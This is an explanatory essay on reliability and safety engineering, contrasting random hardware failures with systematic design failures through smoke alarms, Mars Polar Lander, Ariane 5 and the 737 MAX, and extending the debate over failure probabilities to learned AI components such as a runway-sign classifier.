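# Reliability and safety in systems that fail by design: software and learned AI

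## What do reliability, safety and systematic failure mean?

Reliability engineers study how often products stop working, and safety engineers study how products hurt people. The two fields overlap because many accidents begin with a broken part. Both kinds of engineer distinguish failures caused by parts wearing out from failures caused by a design that was wrong from the start. This distinction matters most for software, which has no parts that wear out. A program fails under conditions its makers did not provide for. It is less settled whether AI systems trained on data fail in the same way.

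The *reliability* of a household smoke alarm is the probability that it performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions, for instance that it sounds whenever smoke of a certain density reaches it during ten years on a dry ceiling. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the specification says. A system can have either property without the other. A deaf man asleep under an alarm that meets its specification is not safe, while an alarm that malfunctions by sounding all night is unreliable, but that failure doesn't cause anyone to be burned.

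A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with certain conditions around it, leads to harm. A dead smoke alarm in an occupied house is a hazard, but it leads to harm only if a fire starts. Leveson adds in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that these conditions are beyond the designers' control. Designers therefore work on the hazard, for example by making dead alarms rarer or easier to notice.

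A *fault* is a defect in the system, such as a cracked solder joint in a smoke alarm. A *failure* is an event in which the system does not do what is required, such as the alarm staying silent when there is smoke. Failure always depends on the requirement. A shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds has failed if it takes longer, even though it closed (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). Lundteigen and Rausand, like many hardware engineers, use "fault" for the disabled state that follows a failure. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use it for the defect that underlies the failure. This sense is more useful for software, because the defect is in the instructions before the program fails and remains there afterwards.

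### Wear, and why spare parts help

The *failure rate* of a device is the chance that it fails in the next short interval, given that it has not failed so far. (Statisticians call this the hazard rate, which is unrelated to hazards in the sense above.) Plotted against age, the failure rate of many electronic products is shaped roughly like a bathtub. It starts high and drops as the defective units fail, stays flat through the useful life, and rises again as wear sets in. The curve is mostly schematic. According to Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology*, a chip maker rarely has enough failure data to fit one to a real population of products, and relies on models instead.

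Most reliability arithmetic takes place on the flat stretch. Call the constant failure rate λ, and let R(t) be the fraction of a large batch of alarms still working at time t. In each short interval dt the batch loses a fraction λdt of its survivors, so dR/dt = -λR. All the alarms work at the start, so R(0) = 1, and the solution is

R(t) = exp(-λt).

The average time to failure under this model is 1/λ. Engineers usually quote it as the *mean time between failures*, or MTBF.

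Field studies of smoke alarms from the late 1970s and early 1980s, which the American consumer safety agency CPSC cites, found that about 3% failed each year, or roughly four failures per million hours of operation. With λ = 0.000004 per hour, the MTBF is 250,000 hours, or 28.5 years, which Pemberton's *Alarm Age Fact Sheet* rounds to one failure every 30 years. Ten years is 87,600 hours, so λt is about 0.35 and R is exp(-0.35), or 0.70, which means that about three in ten alarms would fail within ten years at that rate. Modern alarms probably do much better. The City of Marlborough's *How often should you replace your smoke/carbon monoxide detector?* points to later improvements in chip design, among other changes.

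People often misread an MTBF as a lifespan. At t = 1/λ the formula gives exp(-1), so only 37% of the alarms would reach the "mean" age even if the flat stretch lasted that long, and it may well not. The model is also memoryless, so on the flat stretch a ten-year-old alarm that still works is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. Replacing it therefore gains nothing unless the owner doesn't know whether it works, which pressing the test button would settle. The Marlborough guidance is consistent with this, since it treats scheduled replacement as a backup for monthly testing.

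Spare parts help because different units wear out at different times. If each alarm has a 30% chance of having failed after ten untested years, and the failures are independent, the chance that two alarms in the same hallway have both failed is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. For three alarms it is under 3%. Multiplying the probabilities this way works only if the failures are independent. A power surge that destroys all three alarms at once is a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts or copies fail together for one shared reason. The second and third alarms add little or no protection against it.

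### Random and systematic failure in IEC 61508

The usual names for the two kinds of failure come from IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. The current definitions date from the standard's 2010 edition. Ladkin (2018) quotes them in full in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists.

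A *random hardware failure* is one "occurring at a random time" that results from physical degradation of the hardware. Manufacturing tolerances make components fail after different periods, so equipment with many components fails at predictable rates but at unpredictable times. Ladkin warns that "random" does not have its statistical meaning here, and puts the definition more bluntly as "your kit breaks".

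A *systematic failure* is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can remove that cause. The standard's examples of causes include human error in writing the safety requirements, in designing or installing the hardware, and in designing or coding the software. Under IEC 61508, every failure of a safety-related system belongs to one of the two classes. Software doesn't physically degrade, so all its failures are systematic.

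Suppose a manufacturer programs its smoke alarm to ignore smoke that builds up slowly, to stop complaints about cooking fumes. One night a cigarette sets a sofa smouldering and the room fills with smoke over an hour. The alarm never sounds, even though no part of it has broken.

Every alarm of that model has the same program, so every one would have stayed silent. The household with three in the hallway is no better off than the household with one. Once the sofa smoulders, the chance that all three fail is 1, so the calculation that gave under 3% does not apply. Lundteigen and Rausand make the general point that a copied systematic fault becomes a common-cause failure when the copies meet similar conditions.

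The alarm had its flaw when it left the factory and would still have it after thirty years in a house where nothing smouldered. Lundteigen and Rausand adapt a diagram from the technical report ISO/TR 12489 in which a systematic failure requires both an existing fault and a condition that triggers it. The fault comes from someone's mistake, and the trigger comes from the circumstances in which the system is used. They add that if triggers arrive at random, one can argue that failures do too. Musa and Ackerman make a similar assumption. They model software failures as arriving at a constant average rate, provided that neither the software nor its use changes. This resembles the flat part of the bathtub curve, except that all the randomness is in the inputs and none is in the device. IEC 61508 takes the more pessimistic view that nobody can accurately quantify systematic failure rates, and there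 is a long literature on this disagreement.

Replacing the alarm with another of the same model does not help either. According to a note in the standard, corrective maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause in place. However, an engineer can reproduce a systematic failure by recreating its cause, here by setting a cushion smouldering under any alarm from the production line. Once the manufacturer has properly corrected the program, that particular failure should, in theory, never return. A failure caused by wear cannot be reproduced on demand in this way, and it can return because the replacement part also wears.

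### What the system meets in use

If a flaw does harm only when something triggers it, how often a system fails depends on where people use it. Musa and Ackerman define a program's *operational profile* as the list of inputs it receives, with their relative frequencies. More broadly, the term covers the probability distribution of all the inputs and conditions a system meets in use. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on an input drawn from that profile.

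Suppose that one fire in ten smoulders in family homes, and four in ten in a hostel where guests smoke in bed. Leaving wear aside, the alarm that ignores slow smoke has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 in the homes and 0.4 in the hostel, although the devices are identical. Real alarms have a milder form of this weakness. Ionization alarms generally respond better to flaming fires and photoelectric alarms to smouldering ones, so the NFPA, the American fire protection association, recommends having both kinds. A reliability figure is incomplete without an operational profile, and a figure measured under one profile may be a poor guide to reliability under another.

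A *learned system* gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. A programmer writing rules for a smoke alarm decides what pattern of smoke should set it off. A developer can instead train the alarm by collecting recordings of fires and burnt dinners and having an algorithm adjust thousands or billions of internal numbers until the outputs mostly match the right answers.

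Standards bodies are still working out how to fit such systems into their standards. According to the IEC's project record (2026), voting closes on 13 November 2026 on a third edition of IEC 61508's definitions, which will include three "software technology classes" related to artificial intelligence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

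### Are random failures systematic underneath?

Engineers disagree about where the boundary between random and systematic failures lies, mostly in hardware. The standard example is chips that fail early in their life. IEEE's *Early Life* attributes these failures to defects that are introduced when a factory processes the silicon wafer or assembles and handles the chip, and that appear only under the stress of operation. To a buyer this looks random, since a few chips in a large batch fail in the first weeks and nobody can tell in advance which. But a failure is systematic if only a change of process can remove its cause, and a better manufacturing process would prevent these defects.

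*Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, applies this reasoning to the whole bathtub curve. Early failures get through because the manufacturer did not screen for them. Parts wear out too soon because a designer chose components unsuited to the temperatures they would face. For failures in the flat middle of the curve, a close enough examination of a returned chip may show that a wider track or denser metal at that spot would have prevented the failure. Even measurement noise in a sensor counts as systematic, because the designer could have bought a less noisy sensor. The article then suggests that random failures might be the ones nobody can reproduce, or the ones that could be prevented only by an unpalatable design change, such as a move to a more expensive factory process. The second definition seems more realistic, and it makes the boundary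 between random and systematic failures partly a matter of cost.

Other failures seem random but may count as systematic under the definitions. In the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin, Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected that the definition of random hardware failure looks incomplete, and gave the example of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. Nothing in the memory has degraded, so under the two-way split the flip would have to count as systematic, which is an odd label for an event that affects one alarm and not the one next to it. The standards also differ on human slips. IEC 61508 includes human error in operation among the causes of systematic failure, but under the ISO/TR 12489 definition given in *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon (a drilling-industry glossary), an operator's slip from tiredness or inattention is random.

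The Analog Devices engineer suspects that the argument over classification may be academic, since IEC 61508 contains measures against both random and systematic failures. That is mostly right, though the label an investigator chooses still has consequences. The engineer quotes advice from Exida, a functional safety company, to count every field failure as random until someone proves otherwise, but doubts that this is the cautious choice, because a systematic flaw exposes every unit sold. The doubt seems well founded, since a manufacturer that treats a design flaw as a random failure will send out replacements with the same flaw. Software failures are still classed as systematic, because the engineer assumes at the outset that software has no random failures and excludes it from the discussion.

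### Two disciplines

Reliability engineering and system safety came to differ over what causes accidents. According to Leveson, reliability engineers assume that components fail, so they make components sturdier and add tolerance for the remaining failures. System safety began in the 1950s with the first American intercontinental ballistic missiles. Their builders put great emphasis on safety but still had an unacceptable number of accidents, and they could not blame pilots, as the military usually did, because the missiles had none. Leveson attributes the accidents to the missiles' unprecedented complexity and new technology. Engineers responded by searching for hazardous states before any accident happened and designing them out, including states that a system can reach while all its components work.

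Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that reliability engineering later displaced many of these ideas. She is a leading advocate of system safety, so one might discount this somewhat, but Ladkin's experience on the IEC's committees supports her claim. The IEC has one committee for dependability, which writes the standards for several of the main techniques of safety analysis, and another for IEC 61508. Ladkin, who worked with the dependability committee for a time between 2011 and 2013, recalls its chair telling him, "you are a safety person and we don't do safety". The two committees have almost no members in common and define "systematic failure" differently.

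## How can a reliable system be unsafe?

Reliability engineers make parts sturdier because they assume that accidents come from parts that fail. Leveson grants that this may have been true of older machines, whose designers could predict how the parts would interact and test the whole machine thoroughly. She thinks it is false for machines that depend on software, because software makes it easy to build a machine with more possible interactions than anyone can check.

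She therefore separates two kinds of accident. In a *component failure accident*, at least one part stops doing what its designers required. In a *component interaction accident*, every part works as specified, but together they cause harm. At a British chemical plant, for instance, a computer controlled two valves, one that let catalyst into a reactor and one that supplied cooling water. Nobody told the programmers that the water valve had to open first, and they apparently assumed the order didn't matter. The plant had an accident even though the valves and the computer all worked.

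If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, Leveson would not say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in so short a distance. She concludes that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. In the lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she applies this to software, which she says is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. An inspector cannot certify a program as safe without knowing what it will control.

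A system can also be reliable as a whole and still do harm. A chemical plant can meet its production targets for years while it leaks poison into the surrounding area. The plant's mission is to produce chemicals, and Leveson calls avoiding harm to the neighbours a constraint on how it may do so. The mission and the constraint can conflict. Air traffic controllers can handle more planes per hour by letting them fly closer together, but this raises the risk of collision. Safeguards against accidental detonation also make a nuclear bomb less likely to go off when its owners want it to.

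### Four combinations

Real examples exist for every combination of the two properties:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Navigation software on the Ariane 4 rocket | The same software on Ariane 5 |
| **Unreliable** | Railway track circuits | Early high-pressure steam boilers |

Steam boilers best fit the usual assumption that a more reliable system is safer, because a boiler that burst less often would have killed fewer people. High-pressure steam engines spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. Engineers did not yet understand how pressure built up inside a boiler or how corrosion affected it, so the safety devices they added did not work.

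A track circuit is a fail-safe device, which means it is designed to fail into a harmless state. It passes a small current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch that keeps the signal green as long as the current flows. When a train enters the circuit, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, turning the signal red. A dead battery, a cut wire or a snapped rail has the same effect. These failures often stop trains when the line ahead is clear, so they are a familiar cause of delays, but they don't cause collisions. The design protects only against failures the designers thought of. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, and then the signal may stay green when a train is on the track.

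People can be unreliable and safe too. Leveson points out that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not suit the circumstances. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, followed the instructions from their training, and a reactor partly melted down.

### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its operators never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to find out why. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not be certain of the cause. But in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), it saw "little doubt" that the probable cause was the engines shutting down while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground.

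The lander had three legs, which unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. It read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. To guard against false alarms, the software was not to use the sensor data until the lander had come down to 40 metres, and at that height it had to check the sensors and ignore any that already indicated contact.

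The sensors had a known quirk. The jolt of a leg unfolding usually produced a false contact signal, which in tests lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to span two readings. From there the accident probably went as follows:

1. A leg unfolded and its sensor gave a false signal. The software read it twice and stored the value "touchdown" for that leg.
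2. The jolt died away. The sensor went back to reading "no contact", but nothing in the program reset the stored value.
3. About a minute later the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres. The software checked the sensor, found that it was not indicating contact, and marked it as healthy.
4. The software now had a healthy sensor, a stored touchdown and permission to act, so it cut the engines.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour). The engineers on the next lander fixed the flaw by adding one line of code that reset the stored value.

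No part had broken. The false signals were normal for those sensors, and the engines obeyed their commands. Leveson uses the loss as her leading example of a component interaction accident and writes that the legs and the software both performed as their requirements specified. The software did meet its own specification, but it violated the requirements for the system as a whole. JPL found that the system requirements prohibited using sensor data above 40 metres, and that engineers left this rule out when they transferred those requirements to the software's specification. Even the system requirement did not mention false signals from the legs, so the programmers had no particular reason to suspect that something was missing.

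The project had several chances to catch the mistake. A leg test in June 1997 revealed the false signals two weeks before the programmers reviewed their code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. A year later the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors could not report anything because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians rewired the sensors but did not repeat the test. The testers also tried a sensor that was stuck permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it, but that test covered only a broken sensor, and the lander's sensor was working.

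Before the landing, a team of more than fifty experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible causes of failure, but the contractor's description of the software reassured them. After the loss, a test of the next lander revealed the flaw. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go when he noticed, and was surprised when the software later shut down the engines.

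### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, gives a detailed chain of events. The evidence for it was good because search teams recovered the two navigation units from the wreckage with their memory intact.

These units, called inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and an identical one ran alongside it as a spare. If a unit detected any software exception (an error that interrupts normal calculation), its specification required it to report the failure, store a record of it and shut down its processor. The main computer was then supposed to switch to the spare.

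Each unit also ran an alignment routine, which works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands on the launch pad. The results are meaningless after lift-off, but the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had wanted this extra running time more than ten years earlier, for previous Ariane models, so that the launch team could resume a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without realigning the units, which took 45 minutes or more. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The Board presumes the project kept it because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

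The routine converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions, but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three, including this one, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. But Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and after about 37 seconds the number exceeded the 16-bit limit.

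The spare unit hit the error first and shut down. The active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. The air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

Both navigation units were in working order when they switched themselves off, as their specification required. The Board attributes this requirement to the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. A spare unit helps against such failures, but this spare ran the same program on the same flight, so it shut down too. The Board suggests that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

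The supplier met the specification. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it, which is the main reason nobody tested the units against the new trajectory. The Board thinks that such a test, run on the ground with simulated signals, would have exposed the problem.

Investigators still disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. The Board called it a software design error. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argues that the software engineers were the wrong people to blame. In his view, the mistakes came earlier, when nobody listed horizontal speed as a quantity the system had to cope with or worked out how large it could get. Le Lann had a stake in this conclusion because he was promoting his own method for proving system designs correct, but the Board's finding about the missing trajectory supports him. The software had worked on Ariane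 4 and would probably have kept working there.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some accidents involve both a broken part and a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a vane on the fuselage indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On both flights, one of the vanes gave false readings. On the first, which crashed off Indonesia, the vane was a badly calibrated replacement that read about 21 degrees too high.

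MCAS relied on one vane at a time, although the plane had two. It could also act again after the pilots corrected it, for as long as the false reading lasted. Its designers had specified this behaviour. The Indonesian investigators criticised the reliance on a single vane and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to such a malfunction.

Reliability engineering could have helped, since more reliable vanes would have prevented both crashes. But birds hit vanes and mechanics make mistakes, and under the original requirement any such fault could put an airliner into a dive. Boeing's revised program compares the two vanes, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

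### How often are the requirements to blame?

Leveson claims that nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the twenty years before her book came from flawed requirements, not coding mistakes. She argues that the person who knows how an autopilot should behave is usually not the person who programs it, and some knowledge is lost in passing from one to the other. A specification may require something dangerous, as with the shutdown rule on Ariane 5, or leave out something that safety depends on, as with Mars Polar Lander. The program may also do something that the specification doesn't mention. Sometimes the requirements cover only situations that the people who wrote them thought possible. One F-18 was lost after it got into an attitude that the engineers had assumed it could not reach, and for which its software had no instructions.

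Leveson does not count the accidents behind the claim. Her numerical evidence comes from Lutz (1993), who examined 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft occurred because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed in order to work, or because the programmers had misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the system. According to Leveson, these errors were not mistakes in coding the documented requirements.

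This is decent evidence about two spacecraft, but only limited evidence about other systems. Testers found the errors on the ground, so none of them caused an accident. They found them during integration and system testing, after programmers had tested each unit of code separately. Those earlier tests had probably removed many coding mistakes, which would raise the share of requirements errors among those that remained. However, errors that survive the early tests are the most likely to reach a launch.

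*Out of Control*, a study of industrial control systems by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives a lower figure. It assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents and attributed 44% of them to the specification, 21% to changes made after the system entered service, and 15% to design and implementation. With so few incidents, these figures are rough. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share due to specifications would run from about 27% to 61%. The study also covered control systems in general, not just software, and assigning one primary cause per incident would not suit a case like the 737 MAX. It supports the view that specifications cause more trouble than any other stage of a project, but not that they cause "nearly all" of it.

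### Does "reliable" just mean "does what it ought to do"?

One might object that this depends on an oddly narrow meaning of "reliable". In ordinary speech, a reliable landing system is one that lands the spacecraft. Mars Polar Lander's software was unreliable in this sense, because it ought to have kept the engines running until the lander was on the ground and didn't. If "reliable" means "does what it ought to do", and no system ought to do unacceptable harm, then every reliable system is safe by definition, and Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety disappears.

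Many engineers talk roughly this way. Thomas Young, who led a separate review for NASA, said that the lander's software "should have been designed to prevent spurious signals from causing premature engine shutdown", according to Spaceflight Now. IEC 61508 counts mistakes in the safety requirements as causes of systematic failure, so an accident that Leveson describes as free of failures may well involve a failure under the standard. A 2026 framework for AI agents goes further and counts safety as one dimension of reliability.

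The usual reply is that engineers measure reliability against a written specification, because to estimate a probability of failure they have to count failures, and somebody must decide beforehand what counts as one. Testers can't check a program against a requirement that nobody has thought of. On Mars Polar Lander, the clause about 40 metres was missing from the software specification, and JPL found that nobody tested for it at any level. On Ariane 5, the trajectory was likewise missing from the specification, which led to a missing test. The lander's software could have passed every test in its specification until it arrived at Mars. Its reliability in the broad sense was very poor, but the project had no figure that would have shown this before the landing.

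This reply seems mostly right, but a system can have more than one specification. The lander's software met its own specification but violated the system requirements, so whether it failed depends on which document it is judged against. Leveson also accepts that requirements can be assumed rather than written down, and surely everyone on the project assumed that the engines would run until touchdown. The distinction between a failure and a bad requirement is therefore less clear than her account of the case suggests.

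The broad definition also has a problem, because it combines very different errors in one figure. A track circuit should stop trains when the line ahead is occupied and let them through when it is clear. If both kinds of mistake count equally as unreliability, a circuit that causes a thousand needless delays scores worse than one that causes a single collision. Anyone who cares about collisions will want to count them separately, which amounts to measuring safety. The choice of definition also doesn't help anyone find a missing requirement, which is why Leveson's hazard analysis method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from the harm to be avoided.

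### Is an aligned AI system safe?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, makes a parallel argument about AI. *Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Khlaaf argues that it is therefore a kind of system requirement, since a requirement states what stakeholders need from a system. Safety engineers also have to consider the harm a system does while it meets its requirements. Showing that a model does what its makers intend therefore doesn't show that it is safe, and Khlaaf complains that treating the two as equivalent has let AI developers "abdicate safety".

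She gives the example of a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car should get into the correct lane for a turn. The car can do this by cutting in front of someone, so it also needs a separate safety requirement. Her safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

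If alignment means doing what the makers intend, Khlaaf is clearly right. The navigation units on Ariane 5 shut down exactly as their makers intended. But the definition she quotes refers to *human values*, and most people's values include not running other drivers off the road. A car aligned in this sense would avoid cutting in even if nobody had written a rule against it. It would resemble the operators who prevent accidents by ignoring a bad procedure, and it would be most useful where the specification had gaps. Khlaaf also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, which seems too strong under this broader definition.

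Her other argument is stronger. She expects AI systems to cause harm even when they meet well-intentioned specifications, because they are complex, operate at a large scale and can fail in unknown ways. Developers would then need risk assessments however good the intentions were. One of Leveson's examples about pilots supports this. A pilot who aborts a landing because of danger on the runway is doing the right thing, but at busy airports pilots who did so have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. Better values would not have helped them, because they had no way of knowing about the other plane. An AI system with excellent values could be just as unaware of what is happening around it. Leveson's remedy for the airport is to change the landing and take-off procedures or build new runways, which pilots cannot do themselves.

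## Can the failures of a fixed design be given a probability?

An engineer can estimate how often an aircraft's brakes will fail by combining measured failure rates for the pumps and valves. No such rates exist for the program that controls the brakes, because nothing in it wears out. Some engineers conclude that it makes no sense to give software a probability of failure. Others think it does, provided the probability takes account of how people use the program.

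### The case against a number

Khlaaf belongs to the first group. She criticises AI researchers for borrowing techniques from hardware safety, such as *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the consequences. The method suits parts with well-understood functions and measured failure rates, but software failures are systematic. Her example is a race condition, a design mistake in which two threads of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time.

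She argues that measuring software safety through random failures is "technically infeasible" and would not help anyone find the design problems behind the failures. She thinks these techniques suit machine learning models even less, because the models are so large, complex and nondeterministic.

Civil aviation has long taken a similar approach. Regulators cap the probability of each dangerous event according to its severity (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). For example, an event that slightly increases the crew's workload must have a probability of no more than one in a thousand per flight hour. Engineers divide this allowance among the hardware components, but they assign software a *development assurance level*, which determines how rigorously its developers must look for mistakes and correct them. The level rises with the severity of the consequences.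 The guidelines for software (DO-178C) and for programmable electronics (DO-254) deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

Engineers check the allowances with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to a dangerous event. The recommended practice is to leave mistakes in conventional software out of the tree. The calculation then treats their probability as zero, although surely nobody believes it is. The justification is presumably that rigorous development makes such mistakes rare, and that a made-up number would be worse than none.

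Khlaaf uses a probability in her own example of a risk assessment, where she gives a language model producing biased text a likelihood of between one in a thousand and one in ten. She seems to object to deriving such numbers from the failure rates of components rather than to using them at all.

### Putting the randomness in the inputs

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on software reliability at City University London, are the best-known defenders of the view that such failures can be given a probability. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) draws on their work to restate this view for AI. Zhao agrees with Khlaaf that a flaw in a fixed program is deterministic, but argues that there is still uncertainty because nobody knows all the inputs on which the program fails or which inputs its users will send next.

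Let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, according to the operational profile. The probability of failure on demand is then

p = Σ P(x), summed over every input x on which the program fails.

The programmers determine which inputs are in the sum, and the users determine how much each one contributes. For any single input the chance of failure is either 0 or 1, but the total p can be anything in between because it depends on both the program and how it is used. This is why the same smoke alarm was less reliable in the hostel than in family homes.

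Suppose a program fails on exactly one input, which arrives once in a million uses, so p is 0.000001. New customers then start using the program and send that input once in a hundred uses. For them p is 0.01, so the program fails 10,000 times as often, although the code is the same. If each group uses the program 50 times an hour around the clock, and the inputs arrive independently, the old customers get a failure every 2.3 years on average and the new ones get one every two hours. A deterministic flaw can therefore have a failure rate per hour, but that rate depends on how often customers send the input that triggers it. The Ariane navigation software is an extreme case, because its fatal input had a probability of about 0 on Ariane 4 and about 1 on Ariane 5.

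To estimate p, testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, run the program on each, and count the failures. In the simplest version, which Zhao sets out, the program must stay the same throughout, the testers must reset it between inputs, and the draws must be independent. The testers also need an *oracle*, an accurate way to tell a failure from a success. Each test then resembles the toss of a biased coin, and standard statistics give an estimate of p with a margin of error.

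The estimate is reliable only if these conditions hold. Tests from the wrong profile will bias it, and so will an oracle that misses failures. If the tests resemble one another, 2,000 of them may provide much less information than 2,000 independent tests, and a margin of error that assumes independence will be too narrow.

This answers the charge of technical infeasibility fairly well. The probability exists, and testers can estimate it, although estimating a very low one may take more tests than anyone can run. Some industries already rely on it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards use the probability of failure on demand for systems that act only when called upon, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. Engineers there can describe the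 emergencies that would trigger the system, and those emergencies are rare enough that the engineers can reset everything before the next one.

Khlaaf also complains that such measurements do not help anyone find the flaws. This is true, but as Zhao accepts, finding flaws and estimating how often they cause failures are different jobs. Testers looking for flaws choose difficult and suspicious inputs, while those estimating p imitate ordinary use and may find few flaws they did not already know about. Zhao compares finding flaws to driving lessons, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, and estimating p to a driving test. The mistakes a learner makes in lessons are a poor guide to how often they would make them on an ordinary trip.

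One set of tests can sometimes serve both purposes. Testers try failure-prone inputs more often than users would, then give those results less weight in the estimate to match the operational profile. However, weighting cannot make up for inputs the testers never tried.

### Missing a runway sign

Pai applies the input-based view to a neural network in an aircraft. He expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a failure probability for learned components. The aviation industry may therefore assign failure probabilities to these components, which it has never done for handwritten software.

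His example is a warning system for taxiing aircraft, adapted from another team's design. A camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network checks each image for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. If the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. The pilots also look out for signs, so the system is only a backup and its failure counts as minor. The original designers' fault tree allowed failures of this kind a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight. They assumed that a plane passes two signs on an average flight, so they halved this to a limit of 2 in 10,000 for missing each sign.

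Once trained, the network always gives the same output for the same image, so its mistakes are systematic. Pai defines its probability of failure with the same sum over inputs as Zhao, and proves that for a yes-or-no classifier this probability equals the *generalization error*, the expected share of wrong answers on new inputs from the same source. Machine learning researchers have estimated this error for decades by measuring mistakes on images kept out of training. Their estimates are also estimates of the probability of failure on demand, at least when the test images match the operational profile.

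The system takes 12 images of each sign as the plane approaches and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with a probability of 0.1, and that the misses are independent. The chance of a particular pattern of k misses is 0.1^k × 0.9^(12−k), and there are C(12,k) such patterns, where C(12,k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Hence

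P(sign missed) = Σ C(12,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12−k), summed over k from 7 to 12.

Almost all of the total comes from k = 7. There are 792 ways to choose 7 images out of 12, and each pattern has a chance of about 6 in 100 million, which gives 4.7 in 100,000. The remaining terms bring the total to about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. Pai calculates that the network could miss about 12.4% of images before the system reached the limit.

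A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten has become part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000. This improvement depends on multiplying independent probabilities, as with the three smoke alarms in one hallway.

### When the misses come together

The images are unlikely to be independent. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. At that speed the plane rolls about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves the system roughly 19 metres, or little more than a second, to take all 12 images. The images therefore show the same sign from nearly the same angle in the same light, and snow that covers half the sign in the first will still be there in the twelfth.

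The chance of missing a sign depends heavily on how the misses are spread. In each row below, the network misses the sign in one image out of ten (very slightly more in the second row). The system's limit is 2 missed signs in 10,000.

| How the misses fall | Signs the system misses |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5 in 100,000 |
| On every image of 2 signs in 10,000, and independently on the others | 2.5 in 10,000 |
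| On every image of 1 sign in 10, and never on the others | 1 in 10 |
| On exactly 7 images of about 1 sign in 6, and never on the others | about 1 in 6 |

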